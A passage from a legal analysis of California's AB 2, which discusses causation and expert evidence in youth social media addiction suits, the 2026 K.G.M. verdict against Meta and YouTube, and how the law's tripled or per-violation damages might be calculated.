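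A company could use *Potter* to argue that a feed does not threaten physical injury. The family could answer that sleep loss, starvation and self-injury are physical, and that a platform has a relationship with a child if it tracks her behavior for years and is tailored to her. So far the companies have not stopped claims for depression and anxiety from reaching a jury in Los Angeles, but no appeals court has ruled on the question for social media.

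Emotional harm may be easier to prove than physical illness in one respect. Jurors can award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony, as Kuhl noted in *Social Media Cases* (2025), her Los Angeles Superior Court ruling on the families' scientific witnesses. At a hearing the next month, a defense lawyer argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of an injury. Kuhl asked where the dividing line was, and whether it depended on the distressed person having seen a doctor, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*. The distinction matters most to families who could not afford treatment. A child can describe her own sadness and fear, but a family would be unwise to rely on her word alone to prove a diagnosis such as an eating disorder.

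### The substantial-factor test

California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases, conduct does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The plaintiff has to prove that the conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor, which is a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

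Suppose the 13-year-old girl was also being bullied at school. If the bullying alone would have made her just as depressed, the notifications were not a substantial factor. If she would have been unhappy but able to attend school, and months of broken sleep turned that unhappiness into a depression that kept her at home, the company is liable for the difference. It is liable even if a tougher child would have slept through the buzzing, because a defendant has to take its victim as it finds her. This rule is important because many of the children who become ill after heavy use will already have been vulnerable.

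Kuhl used a similar example in her ruling. A worker who is fired unlawfully may claim that losing her job left her too depressed to go out for six months, while her employer points out that she was getting divorced at the time. Juries regularly have to separate causes like these. In the social media cases, they must also exclude any harm caused by the companies' publication of other people's posts, which Kuhl conceded "may not be an easy task".

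### Which experts a jury may hear

Lawyers separate the two causal questions and often use different witnesses for each. An expert on general causation testifies about whether something can cause a type of harm in people. An expert on specific causation, who knows the plaintiff's history, testifies about whether it caused that harm in the plaintiff. A family generally needs both kinds of evidence for a medical condition, just as a patient who had never smoked would not be helped by proof that smoking causes cancer.

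Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a California judge must exclude an expert's opinion if it rests on unreliable material, does not follow from the material the expert relied on, or is speculative. But the judge must not choose between competing experts or decide who is right about the science.

The companies asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the families' experts on general causation. She compared the request with two recent appeals. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a trial judge had excluded experts who linked diesel exhaust to a man's lymphoma, because no study had drawn exactly that conclusion. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert can draw a reasonable inference from incomplete research. In the *Onglyza* cases (2023), an expert had relied on one clinical trial to conclude that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. He ignored studies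 of patients that found no such link and admitted that the trial's result could have been chance. The appeals court upheld the decision to exclude him.

Kuhl thought the families' experts were closer to *Garner*, and on 22 September 2025 she allowed ten of the eleven to testify. One of them, Gary Goldfield, had reviewed five years of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) and then applied the Bradford Hill criteria. Epidemiologists use these nine criteria to judge whether an association is causal. They include whether the exposure came first and whether more of it brings more harm. The companies objected that Goldfield had lumped different platforms and different illnesses together. Kuhl replied that they had not shown that their platforms were too different to study scientifically as a group, and that they could cross-examine him.

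The companies' best criticism was that Kara Bagot, a child psychiatrist, could not name any study in which two groups saw the same posts through different features. Without such a study, it is hard to know whether a teenager suffers because of infinite scroll or because of the posts she sees. Kuhl reasoned that studies finding harm regardless of content point toward the features. That is enough to put Bagot's opinion before a jury, but a study that does not measure content cannot rule it out as the cause, because everyone in the study saw some content.

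Kuhl excluded only one of the plaintiffs' eleven experts (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). That expert, Lotte Rubaek, is a Danish psychologist who treats young people who self-harm and had sat on an advisory board for Meta. Rubaek had clinical experience but had not systematically reviewed the research, and Kuhl saw no method behind Rubaek's view that design features cause self-harm. Kuhl also barred Goldfield from testifying about what the companies "knew or should have known", and Bagot from testifying about their intentions, because a scientist has no special insight into either.

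In March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts before a federal trial brought by a Kentucky school district, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). Lawyers at Hollingsworth LLP criticized the handling of the families' experts in the federal cases in *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026). They argued that some federal judges leave juries to decide whether an expert's method is reliable, although a 2023 rule change stressed that this is the judge's job. The criticism does not directly affect AB 2 suits in state court, where *Sargon* applies.

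For specific causation, the most useful witness is often someone who treated the child before any lawyer was involved. MLex's *Calif. judge draws evidentiary lines ahead of bellwether social-media trial* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Kuhl allowed treating physicians to give opinions on causation they had formed while caring for a patient. She also allowed evidence of bullying. In April, she refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes, including sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Admitting this evidence is fair to the companies, which could hardly defend themselves without it, but it means a family who sues should expect opposing lawyers to go through the worst events of the child's life in front of a jury.

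### Research on social media and adolescent mental health

In 2023, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and concluded that it did not establish an effect on the health of adolescents as a whole. The companies quoted this conclusion to the Los Angeles Superior Court. Chamber of Progress, which opposed AB 2, cited the same report against the bill, according to the California Legislature's Senate Judiciary Committee in 2026. The report did not conclude that social media is safe. Many of the studies were one-time surveys, which cannot show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time on social media.

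Larger studies have since followed the same children over time. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) tracked 11,876 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When a child used social media more than usual for that child, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. The association was modest, with coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 in successive years. A rise in symptoms did not predict more use afterward, which counts against the idea that depression was driving the use.

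In a British study of similar design, however, heavier social media use did not predict more anxiety or depression the following year, for boys or for girls. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and reported the results in the winter of 2025–26. Both studies relied on children's own reports of how much they used social media, which are often inaccurate. The conflict between the studies is unresolved, though differences in how they measured use and symptoms might explain it.

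Compulsive use may be a better thing to measure than the time a child spends online. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths* (Xiao et al., 2025) studied 4,285 children and asked about signs of compulsion, such as being unable to stop or feeling distressed without the phone. Children whose addictive use of social media increased over the years were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behavior as those whose addictive use stayed low. Total screen time did not predict suicidal behavior. These findings fit the families' theory better than studies of average hours do, because the families accuse the companies of building features that are hard to stop using. But the study was observational, and some children may become compulsive about their phones because they are already unwell.

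Randomized experiments avoid this problem because people are assigned at random to stop using the platform. In the largest, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025), researchers paid tens of thousands of American adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. People who left Instagram for six weeks scored 0.041 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression than people who left for one week. For Facebook, the difference was 0.060. An improvement of 0.041 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

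An effect this small gives the companies a good answer to the claim that Instagram makes most of its users ill, but it is much weaker evidence about a girl who joined at nine. The participants were adults, they stopped for only six weeks, and their friends stayed online. They also gave up the whole service, including whatever they enjoyed about it, so the experiment did not test autoplay or notifications separately.

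### Why an average cannot settle one child's case

An app can seriously harm a minority of children even if its average effect is small. Suppose that, of 1,000 children, 100 would be depressed if a certain app did not exist. The app makes another 20 depressed, but 15 of the original 100 avoid depression because they find friends on it. A survey would find 105 depressed children instead of 100, and most studies would be too small to detect the difference. The app would still have made 20 children ill, and having helped 15 others would not be a defense to the claims of those 20.

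The same numbers also show why a diagnosis and an account on the app are not enough to prove causation. The app caused only 20 of the 105 cases of depression, or about 19 percent. A jury that knew nothing else about a plaintiff would have to conclude that the app was probably not the cause.

Statistics alone could show that the app was the more likely cause of a child's harm only if it at least doubled the risk. The risk ratio for increasing addictive use is 2.14, just above that threshold. If the whole association were causal, that use would account for about 53 percent of the cases among children with increasing addictive use. Nobody has shown that it is all causal, so a careful family would not base its case on the figure.

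Evidence about the particular child can greatly raise or lower the odds that social media harmed her. Jurors would want to know whether she was well before she opened an account, whether her symptoms followed her use, and what happened when she lost her phone for a month. They can see from the company's logs whether she was scrolling at 2 a.m. on the nights she reported not sleeping. If this evidence supports the family's claim, they can win even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero. Without it they should probably lose, even if later research finds a large average effect.

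### The K.G.M. trial

K.G.M., whose first name is Kaley, was 20 when a jury heard her case. She testified that she began using social media at 6, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026), a report by the local news site MyNewsLA. She started with YouTube and joined Instagram at 9. She sued over addiction to both platforms and the anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia that she said followed. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

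Meta and Google tried to end the case before it reached a jury, arguing that K.G.M. had no real evidence that design features, rather than other people's posts, had harmed her. Kuhl refused in November 2025, in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, that autoplay on YouTube contributed to her addiction, and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression and made her more insecure. Kuhl found that this testimony, together with Bagot's opinion that such features can cause these harms, was enough for a trial. She agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex", but thought this was a reason to let jurors decide them.

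K.G.M.'s mother gave evidence that supported the separate claim that the companies had failed to warn. Neither she nor her daughter had ever seen a warning about Instagram's safety. She learned of the dangers from *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps, and testified that if she had known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". The companies replied that no warning would have changed anything, and Meta added that K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service. The families' expert on warnings had in mind a large, prominent warning, which a parent would be more likely to notice than a clause in the terms.

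At the trial, the plaintiff called Anna Lembke, an addiction psychiatrist at Stanford, to explain how social media can become addictive. K.G.M. and her therapist described her compulsive use and body dysmorphia. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, disputed that people can be clinically addicted to social media but accepted that some use it more than is good for them.

Meta's main defense was that K.G.M.'s troubles had other causes. Its lawyers took the jury through her health records and pointed to emotional abuse, bullying and body-image problems. YouTube's lawyers stressed how little time she had spent on its service. Meta's argument was serious, because many children with such a history become depressed without social media. But under the substantial-factor test, the companies had to persuade the jurors that their features had added little or nothing to her suffering, not just that it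 had another plausible cause.

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. They gave their verdict on 25 March 2026. (The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 2 wrongly has the trial ending in January.)

They answered the same seven questions about each company. Two concerned negligence, as Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) shows for Meta:

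- Was the company negligent in designing or operating its platform?
- Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The other five concerned warnings:

- Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to a minor using it in a foreseeable way?
- Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize this?
- Did it fail to warn adequately?
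- Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions?
- Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to every question for both Meta and YouTube. K.G.M.'s lawyers said ten jurors sided with her on each question and two with the companies, according to techyes' *Meta google instagram youtube social media addiction trial kgm jury decision* (2026). California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case, so two more votes for the companies would have prevented a verdict.

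The questions did not require the jurors to name the negligent feature, identify K.G.M.'s illness, or decide whether she was addicted. Some could have blamed autoplay while others blamed the lack of a warning. That didn't prevent an ordinary award, but a judge applying AB 2 would also need to know how many violations there had been, and would have to ask the jury more detailed questions.

The $3 million in actual damages was for pain and suffering, according to EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The jury also found by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than negligence requires, that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. It awarded the $3 million in punitive damages after a second, shorter phase of the trial. Meta's 70 percent share of the total came to $4.2 million and Google's 30 percent to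 $1.8 million, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026).

The verdict was one jury's view of one woman's evidence, so other juries don't have to accept that Instagram can cause depression. It is also little evidence of how often Instagram does so. But it showed, contrary to the companies' hopes, that a family can prove causation to a jury even when the plaintiff had a troubled childhood and the science is unsettled.

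### The ruling in June and the appeals in July

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to enter judgment in their favor despite the verdict, or to order a new trial. She refused both requests on 9 June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

A judge can overturn a verdict outright only if no substantial evidence supports it. When asked for a new trial, a California judge can reweigh the evidence, but should grant one for weak evidence only if the jury clearly should have decided otherwise. Kuhl's refusal of a new trial therefore means slightly more than that the evidence could support the verdict, but she might still have voted differently as a juror.

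Judge Kuhl's 26-page ruling found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", and reached a similar conclusion about YouTube, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She also upheld the punitive damages. YouTube had argued that no evidence showed that it actually believed its service was hurting young people. Kuhl found substantial evidence that YouTube had put profits ahead of their safety, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from K.G.M.'s lawyers.

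Meta filed a notice of appeal in early July, and YouTube followed on 13 July, as ABC News reported. Their arguments will come in later filings. The companies will probably find it hard to challenge the jury's findings about K.G.M., because appeals courts do not hear witnesses and generally accept findings supported by substantial evidence. They have a better chance on questions of law, which an appeals court decides for itself. Those include Section 230 and free speech, and could include whether Kuhl should have let the families' experts testify.

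### Fault by the child, a parent or someone else

Under an exception in Section 1714, a company is not responsible to the extent that the injured person has "brought the injury upon themselves". That exception once barred the entire claim if the plaintiff had been even slightly careless. In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), the California Supreme Court replaced that rule with comparative fault, under which a plaintiff who is 10 percent responsible loses 10 percent of the damages.

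Jurors compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and a child under five cannot be negligent. A 16-year-old who tried a choking challenge after watching a film about deaths from the challenge might bear a substantial share of the fault. A company would have a weaker case for blaming a 13-year-old for scrolling too much when the claim is that it designed the feed to defeat her self-control.

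A parent's carelessness can reduce what the company pays, even though it does not count as the child's own. Since voters passed Proposition 51 in 1986, each defendant has owed damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses only in proportion to its own share of the fault. For medical bills and other financial losses, a defendant can owe the whole sum, less the child's own share, and then try to recover part of it from the others at fault. The company can ask the jury to assign a percentage of the fault to people who are not in the lawsuit, if it has evidence that they were to blame.

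This could matter a great deal when a third person committed a crime. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in a bar's parking lot, and the jury found the bar negligent for its poor lighting and security. It assigned 75 percent of the fault to the attacker, 20 percent to the bar and 5 percent to the victim, so the bar owed only a fifth of the damages for pain and suffering. A platform that negligently introduced a child to a blackmailer would ask for a similar division, and the child would be unlikely to collect much from the blackmailer.

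Suppose the girl in the earlier example has $600,000 in actual damages, $100,000 for treatment and $500,000 for suffering. The jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the company, 20 percent to her father, 10 percent to a bully and 10 percent to the girl herself. Her father had let her keep the phone in her bedroom after a doctor advised against it. The company owes $90,000 for the treatment and $300,000 for the suffering, or $390,000 altogether.

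In the K.G.M. case, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* for damages let the jury assign shares of responsibility to Meta and YouTube, but not to K.G.M., her mother, TikTok or Snap. Under AB 2, companies will have more reason to ask juries to assign shares to others as well. The law triples "the child's actual damages" without specifying whether that means all of the child's losses or only the part the sued company owes. The girl with the careless father would receive $1.8 million under the first reading and $1.17 million under the second.

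## How much can a company be made to pay?

A company that loses a suit under AB 2 owes three times the child's actual damages or $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million), whichever is larger. When the child's losses are small, the award depends almost entirely on the number of violations, and the law does not specify how to count them.

### The formula

Call the number of violations *n* and the child's actual damages *D*. Under the formula that the California Legislature enacted, the company owes the larger of:

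- $5,000 × *n*, up to $1,000,000;
- 3 × *D*.

The first branch reaches its $1 million ceiling at 200 violations, while the second has no ceiling. Once the child's losses (*D*) exceed about $333,333, tripling them gives more than $1 million, so the second branch pays more regardless of the number of violations. Below that level, the second branch pays more whenever the losses exceed about $1,667 per violation, or about $16,667 for ten violations.

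| | Actual damages | Violations | First branch | Second branch | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss, one violation | $1,200 | 1 | $5,000 | $3,600 | $5,000 |
| Small loss, many violations | $8,000 | 120 | $600,000 | $24,000 | $600,000 |
| The K.G.M. award | $3,000,000 | Any number | At most $1,000,000 | $9,000,000 | $9,000,000 |

The last row is only an illustration, because AB 2 does not apply to K.G.M.'s suit. AB 2's formula would have entitled her to $9 million for negligence alone, compared with the $6 million the jury awarded, including punitive damages. If the two companies had split the $9 million in the same proportions as the real award, Meta would have owed $6.3 million instead of $4.2 million, and Google $2.7 million instead of $1.8 million.

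The judge would presumably triple the damages after the verdict. Federal antitrust law also triples damages, and judges in those cases generally do not tell the jurors about the tripling, because they might lower their award to offset it. California judges will have to decide whether to do the same in AB 2 cases.

Some descriptions of the formula are wrong. The Senate Judiciary Committee mistakenly described it as "$5,000 to $1 million per violation". The same phrase appears in the committee's *Social media platforms* (2024), an analysis of AB 3172, so staff may have copied it two years later. In a letter opposing the bill, TechNet (2026) likewise put the exposure at up to $1 million "per violation per child per social media platform". On that reading, ten violations could cost a company $10 million, whereas the first branch of the formula gives $50,000.

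TechNet also warned of judgments "in the hundreds of millions per case". One child could receive $100 million only if the actual damages exceeded $33 million, about eleven times what the jury found in K.G.M.'s case. A suit that joined many children could reach hundreds of millions, but each child would have to prove an injury.

### Similar formulas in other California laws

Lowenthal's formula resembles one that California already used for eavesdropping. Under Penal Code section 637.2, part of the state's Invasion of Privacy Act, a person can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times actual damages, whichever is greater. The plaintiff need not have suffered actual damages, and there is no ceiling per person.

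Claims can reach billions of dollars when many people sue together. In 2025, users of Flo, a period-tracking app, won a privacy verdict against Meta and asked for $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). Their lawyer thought there might be 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025), which would make the total $8 billion. A single case under AB 2 is much less likely to produce such a figure. Even if a million children received the same notifications, each would have to show that the company's negligence had injured them, and their medical histories would differ.

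The Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate against customers, gives juries more discretion than AB 2 does. A business that violates it owes the customer's actual damages plus any further amount the jury chooses, up to three times those damages and never less than $4,000. It also pays the customer's legal fees. Under AB 2 the tripling is automatic, so a jury that thinks a company made an understandable mistake cannot choose a smaller multiple. It can still find the company not negligent or put a low figure on the child's losses.

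AB 1394, the 2023 law on platforms and the sexual abuse of children, sets much higher amounts for worse conduct. A platform that knowingly facilitates the commercial sexual exploitation of a child owes between $1 million and $4 million for each act of exploitation. A company that mishandles a child's report of sexual images of themselves can owe up to $250,000 per violation, plus actual damages and legal fees. Since AB 2's remedies are cumulative, a family could sue under both laws. AB 2 would be most useful where the exploitation was not commercial, or where the platform was careless but did not know what effect its features had.

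### What counts as a violation?

A child's award can be several times larger or smaller depending on what counts as a "violation." Suppose an app's notifications wake a 13-year-old girl four times a night on 150 nights, and its autoplay then keeps her watching. She becomes depressed, and a jury finds that the company was careless about both features and that her actual damages are $60,000.

| What a court counts | Violations | First branch | Company owes |
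|---|---|---|---|
| Each injury | 1 | $5,000 | $180,000 |
| Each careless feature | 2 | $10,000 | $180,000 |
| Each night | 150 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Each notification | 600 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the first two rows, the company owes the tripled sum because it is larger. If the girl's losses had been $400,000, she would have received $1.2 million on every reading, so the count would not have mattered.

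The company would argue that violations should be counted by injury. AB 2 applies to a platform that violates Section 1714 "by causing injury to a child", and no one is liable under that section for carelessness that injures nobody. A child's depression would then count as one violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), in which the attorney general had sued encyclopedia sellers over false sales pitches, the California Supreme Court similarly counted the number of customers deceived rather than the number of lies each customer heard.

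The $1 million ceiling makes this reading hard to accept. A child would need 200 separate injuries to reach it, and courts try not to interpret a statute in a way that leaves part of it without effect. Counting careless features has the same weakness, since no app has 200 of them, but it fits the way families plead their cases and experts discuss them.

Counting days or nights would make the ceiling matter. California already does something similar under the Unruh Act, which lets disabled customers claim for each occasion on which they were denied full access to a building, but not for each defect in it. A customer who meets a steep ramp and a narrow door on the same visit has one claim. Under the same rule, the girl's case would involve 150 violations, not 300. The company could answer that the Legislature says so when it wants violations counted by the day. AB 587, from which AB 2 takes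 its definition of a platform, treats each day of certain failures as a violation, but AB 2 has no such wording.

TechNet feared that "every platform feature, every interaction between users, and every post" could support a suit. Counting individual notifications would come closest to that. But the formula's history weighs against counting acts that did no harm, because Lowenthal amended AB 3172 to tie the $5,000 branch to a finding of negligence, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Social media platforms* (2024). A family that wants to count 600 notifications would therefore probably have to connect them to the injury. It could do this fairly easily for a run of bad nights, using the app's logs and the girl's school attendance, but it would struggle to show that any particular notification made a difference.

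Until 2017, California's Invasion of Privacy Act provided for $5,000 in damages without adding "per violation". Faegre Drinker's *Courts Disagree About the Calculation of Statutory Damages* (2017) describes how two federal judges in California read the old text differently. One held that a plaintiff could get only $5,000 per lawsuit. The other thought that each violation had always counted and that the Legislature had merely clarified this by adding the words. AB 2 says "per violation", so a company cannot plausibly argue for a single payment per lawsuit. But violations are harder to count under AB 2 than in the privacy cases, which were mostly about recorded phone calls, because carelessness in running a feed has no natural unit.

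A recent judgment in New Mexico shows how much a penalty can depend on the number of violations counted. In October 2026, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). Mathew pointed to 26 deceptive statements, but the jury had found 43,899,725 violations, or about 1.7 million for each statement. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been nearly $219.5 billion. Mathew reduced the amount to about $570 per violation. Meta will appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

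A California judge could not make that reduction just by choosing a lower rate, because AB 2 fixes the amount at $5,000 per violation. The ceiling makes a reduction less necessary, since even 43.9 million violations against one child would cost a company $1 million under the first branch.

A court will probably count either separate careless practices or separate occasions on which those practices contributed to the injury. The ceiling slightly favors counting occasions, as does section 4 of the Civil Code, which tells courts to read the code liberally to achieve its aims. But the question is close enough that trial judges could easily disagree, and the first families to rely on a high count will be taking a risk.

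### Is the tripled sum added to the ordinary award?

Depending on how the law is read, a child with $600,000 in actual damages might receive $1.8 million in total, or $1.8 million on top of the $600,000. The second total would be $2.4 million, four times the actual damages instead of three.

The company has the stronger argument on whether the family can collect ordinary compensation for negligence on top of AB 2's damages. California courts do not let a plaintiff collect twice for the same loss, and three times the child's actual damages already includes those damages once. Lawmakers also removed "in addition to any other remedy" from the bill in April 2025, which suggests that they did not intend the two sums to be added, although the committee's staff called the removal a technical change. The family's best argument is that AB 2 describes its remedies as "cumulative" to those in other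 law, which include ordinary compensation for negligence.

The Legislature has worded other statutes differently when it wanted to add statutory damages to actual damages. For example, Civil Code section 1799.303 entitles a person to "all of the following relief" and lists actual damages and statutory damages as separate items. AB 2 instead tells the court to pick the larger of two amounts. The most natural reading is that the child receives the statutory damages in place of the ordinary award, so $1.8 million is the likelier figure.

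The same reasoning should apply to the first branch, although the family's argument is a little stronger there because a fixed sum per violation does not obviously include any compensation. For the child with $1,200 in losses and one violation, the award would be $5,000 under that reasoning and $6,200 under the family's argument.

### Punitive damages

A family that wins both punitive damages and AB 2's probably cannot keep both for the same conduct.

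California courts have often refused to punish a defendant twice for one wrong. In *Marshall v. Brown* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that a man could not collect both tripled damages under an employment statute and punitive damages. In *Troensegaard v. Silvercrest Industries* (1985), it applied the same rule to the buyer of a defective mobile home, who had won both punitive damages and a penalty under a consumer warranty law. In such cases the plaintiff can pursue both remedies but must eventually choose one.

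This rule covers AB 2 only if the law's extra damages are a punishment. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Los Angeles Unified School District v. Superior Court* (2023) suggests that they are. That case involved a statute that let courts triple the damages for childhood sexual abuse by an adult if the abuse came after someone covered up an earlier assault. The court held that the school district did not have to pay the increase because it was mainly punitive, and public bodies are immune from such damages. AB 2's extra damages also go beyond compensation, and the Legislature justified them as a way to prevent injuries.

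The family would again point to the word "cumulative". But the warranty law in *Troensegaard* also called its remedies cumulative, and the buyer still had to choose. The Legislature can explicitly allow both when it wants to. Under the California Code, a person who invades someone's privacy to photograph them is liable for up to three times the victim's damages and "may also be liable for punitive damages".

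A family that does have to choose would compare three times its actual damages under AB 2 with its actual damages plus the punitive award under the ordinary route. The ordinary route pays more only when punitive damages exceed twice the actual damages. With K.G.M.'s figures, the family would choose $9 million under AB 2 over $6 million. If the jury had set punitive damages at $10 million, the family would choose the ordinary route and receive $13 million. AB 2 would then add nothing to the judgment, but it would still protect the family if an appeals court threw out the finding of malice.

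### More than one company at fault

Most families sue several companies, because most teenagers use several apps. AB 2 makes "a social media platform" liable for three times "the child's actual damages", but it does not specify each company's share when several are liable.

Suppose a boy has $1 million in actual damages, all for pain and suffering, and the jury puts 60 percent of the fault on one platform and 40 percent on another. If each platform owes three times its own share, the first pays $1.8 million and the second pays $1.2 million. If each owes three times the full $1 million, they pay $3 million each, and the boy receives six times his actual damages.

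A court will probably avoid the second result, even though it follows from a literal reading. Under Proposition 51, a defendant owes damages for suffering only in proportion to its own fault, and the Legislature gave no sign that it meant to depart from that rule. Multiplying each share by three also keeps the total at three times the boy's losses, however many companies he sues.

The first branch, by contrast, depends on each company's own violations. TechNet's phrase "per social media platform" seems right here. Each liable platform has its own $1 million ceiling, so a child who proved 200 violations by each of five companies could claim $5 million. A company with a small share of the fault could owe more than that share suggests. If a platform was 10 percent responsible for losses of $300,000, tripling its share would give $90,000, but if it had committed 100 violations, it would owe $500,000.

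Settlements are common in these cases, and a settlement with one company normally does not reduce what another owes for pain and suffering. California courts do subtract it from what the other company owes for medical bills and other financial losses, but AB 2 does not specify whether they should do so before or after tripling the damages.

A girl with $1 million in financial losses might settle with one company for $400,000 of those losses. The other company then owes $1.8 million if the court subtracts the settlement before tripling her losses, or $2.6 million if it subtracts afterward. Federal courts subtract afterward in antitrust cases, partly because subtracting first would reduce what the plaintiff can recover from the other defendants by three dollars for each dollar of settlement. That reasoning fits AB 2 equally well, and subtracting first would give the girl good reason not to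 settle with anyone.

### When the child has died

If a child dies, AB 2 almost certainly triples only the estate's damages for what the child lost before dying, not the parents' damages for their own loss.

In a hypothetical case, a boy dies two days after copying a choking challenge. His hospital care cost $40,000, and a jury awards $200,000 for his suffering over those two days and $5 million to his parents. The law would triple the estate's $240,000 to $720,000, or raise it to as much as $1 million if there were enough violations. It would not increase the parents' $5 million. If the boy had survived with a brain injury that required $5 million in care, tripling that amount alone would have given him $15 million.

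Under AB 2, a company may owe far more for severely injuring a child than for causing a child's death. Negligence law has long had this gap because lifetime care is expensive, but AB 2 widens it. Lawmakers probably did not want this, since their findings mention "child deaths."

The estate's right to the extra damages looks fairly secure. Section 377.34 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets an estate recover penalties and punitive damages that the dead person could have claimed, and AB 2's damages should qualify whether a court treats them as penalties or as punitive damages. The amount is less certain, because California traditionally did not compensate estates for pain and suffering, and the current exception covers only suits filed before 2030. If it lapses, the boy's estate will have $40,000 to triple instead of $240,000, and its recovery will depend more heavily on the number of violations.

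### Legal fees

AB 2 leaves a family to pay its lawyer out of the award. The lawyer usually takes a percentage, which a judge has to approve if the client is still a child.

Tripling the damages can more than cover the lawyer's fee. If a child has $300,000 in actual damages and the lawyer takes a third of the award, an ordinary award leaves the child with $200,000. Under AB 2, the award is $900,000 and the child keeps $600,000.

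AB 2's $5,000 award will support hardly any lawsuits unless courts let families count dozens of violations. A lawyer's one-third share of $5,000 is $1,667, which would not pay for a day of an expert witness's time, and a family suing a social media company is likely to need several experts. The Unruh Act's minimum award is only $4,000, but it supports a great many lawsuits because the losing business also pays the customer's lawyer.

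A separate California statute lets judges order a defendant to pay legal fees when a suit secures an important benefit for the public. A family suing for a large award of its own would rarely qualify, because the potential award already gave it enough reason to sue.

### Constitutional limits on the size of an award

Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the law, prevents states from imposing grossly excessive awards. The U.S. Supreme Court applies one test to amounts that a legislature sets and a stricter one to punitive damages that a jury chooses.

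The test for statutory amounts comes from *St. Louis, I.M. & S. Railway v. Williams* (1919). A railroad had overcharged two sisters 66 cents each, and each won a $75 penalty under an Arkansas law. The Supreme Court upheld the penalties, which were about 114 times the overcharge. It said a penalty is unconstitutional only if it is "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense" and obviously unreasonable. The Court also refused to compare the penalties with the sisters' loss, because the state could consider the public's interest in making railroads obey the law.

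*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) set the stricter test. An insurer that had treated a customer badly faced $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court reversed the punitive award, saying that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. It added that when compensation is substantial, a ratio of one to one might be the limit.

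AB 2's tripling should survive either test in most cases. A third of the tripled sum is compensation, so the extra part is only twice the actual damages. The Court in *State Farm* mentioned the long history of laws that double, triple or quadruple damages. One of its main concerns was that a jury's punitive award can come as a surprise, but under AB 2 a company knows the multiple in advance.

A company's best argument would rely on *Roby v. McKesson* (2009). The California Supreme Court cut a $15 million punitive award to about $1.9 million, the same as the compensation, partly because the employer's conduct was not especially blameworthy. A company that was merely careless, and already owed $3 million for a plaintiff's suffering, could argue that the Constitution allows only another $3 million, not $6 million. But a jury chose the amount in *Roby*. When a legislature has fixed the formula,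 courts generally apply *Williams*, and a ratio of two to one is unremarkable under that test.

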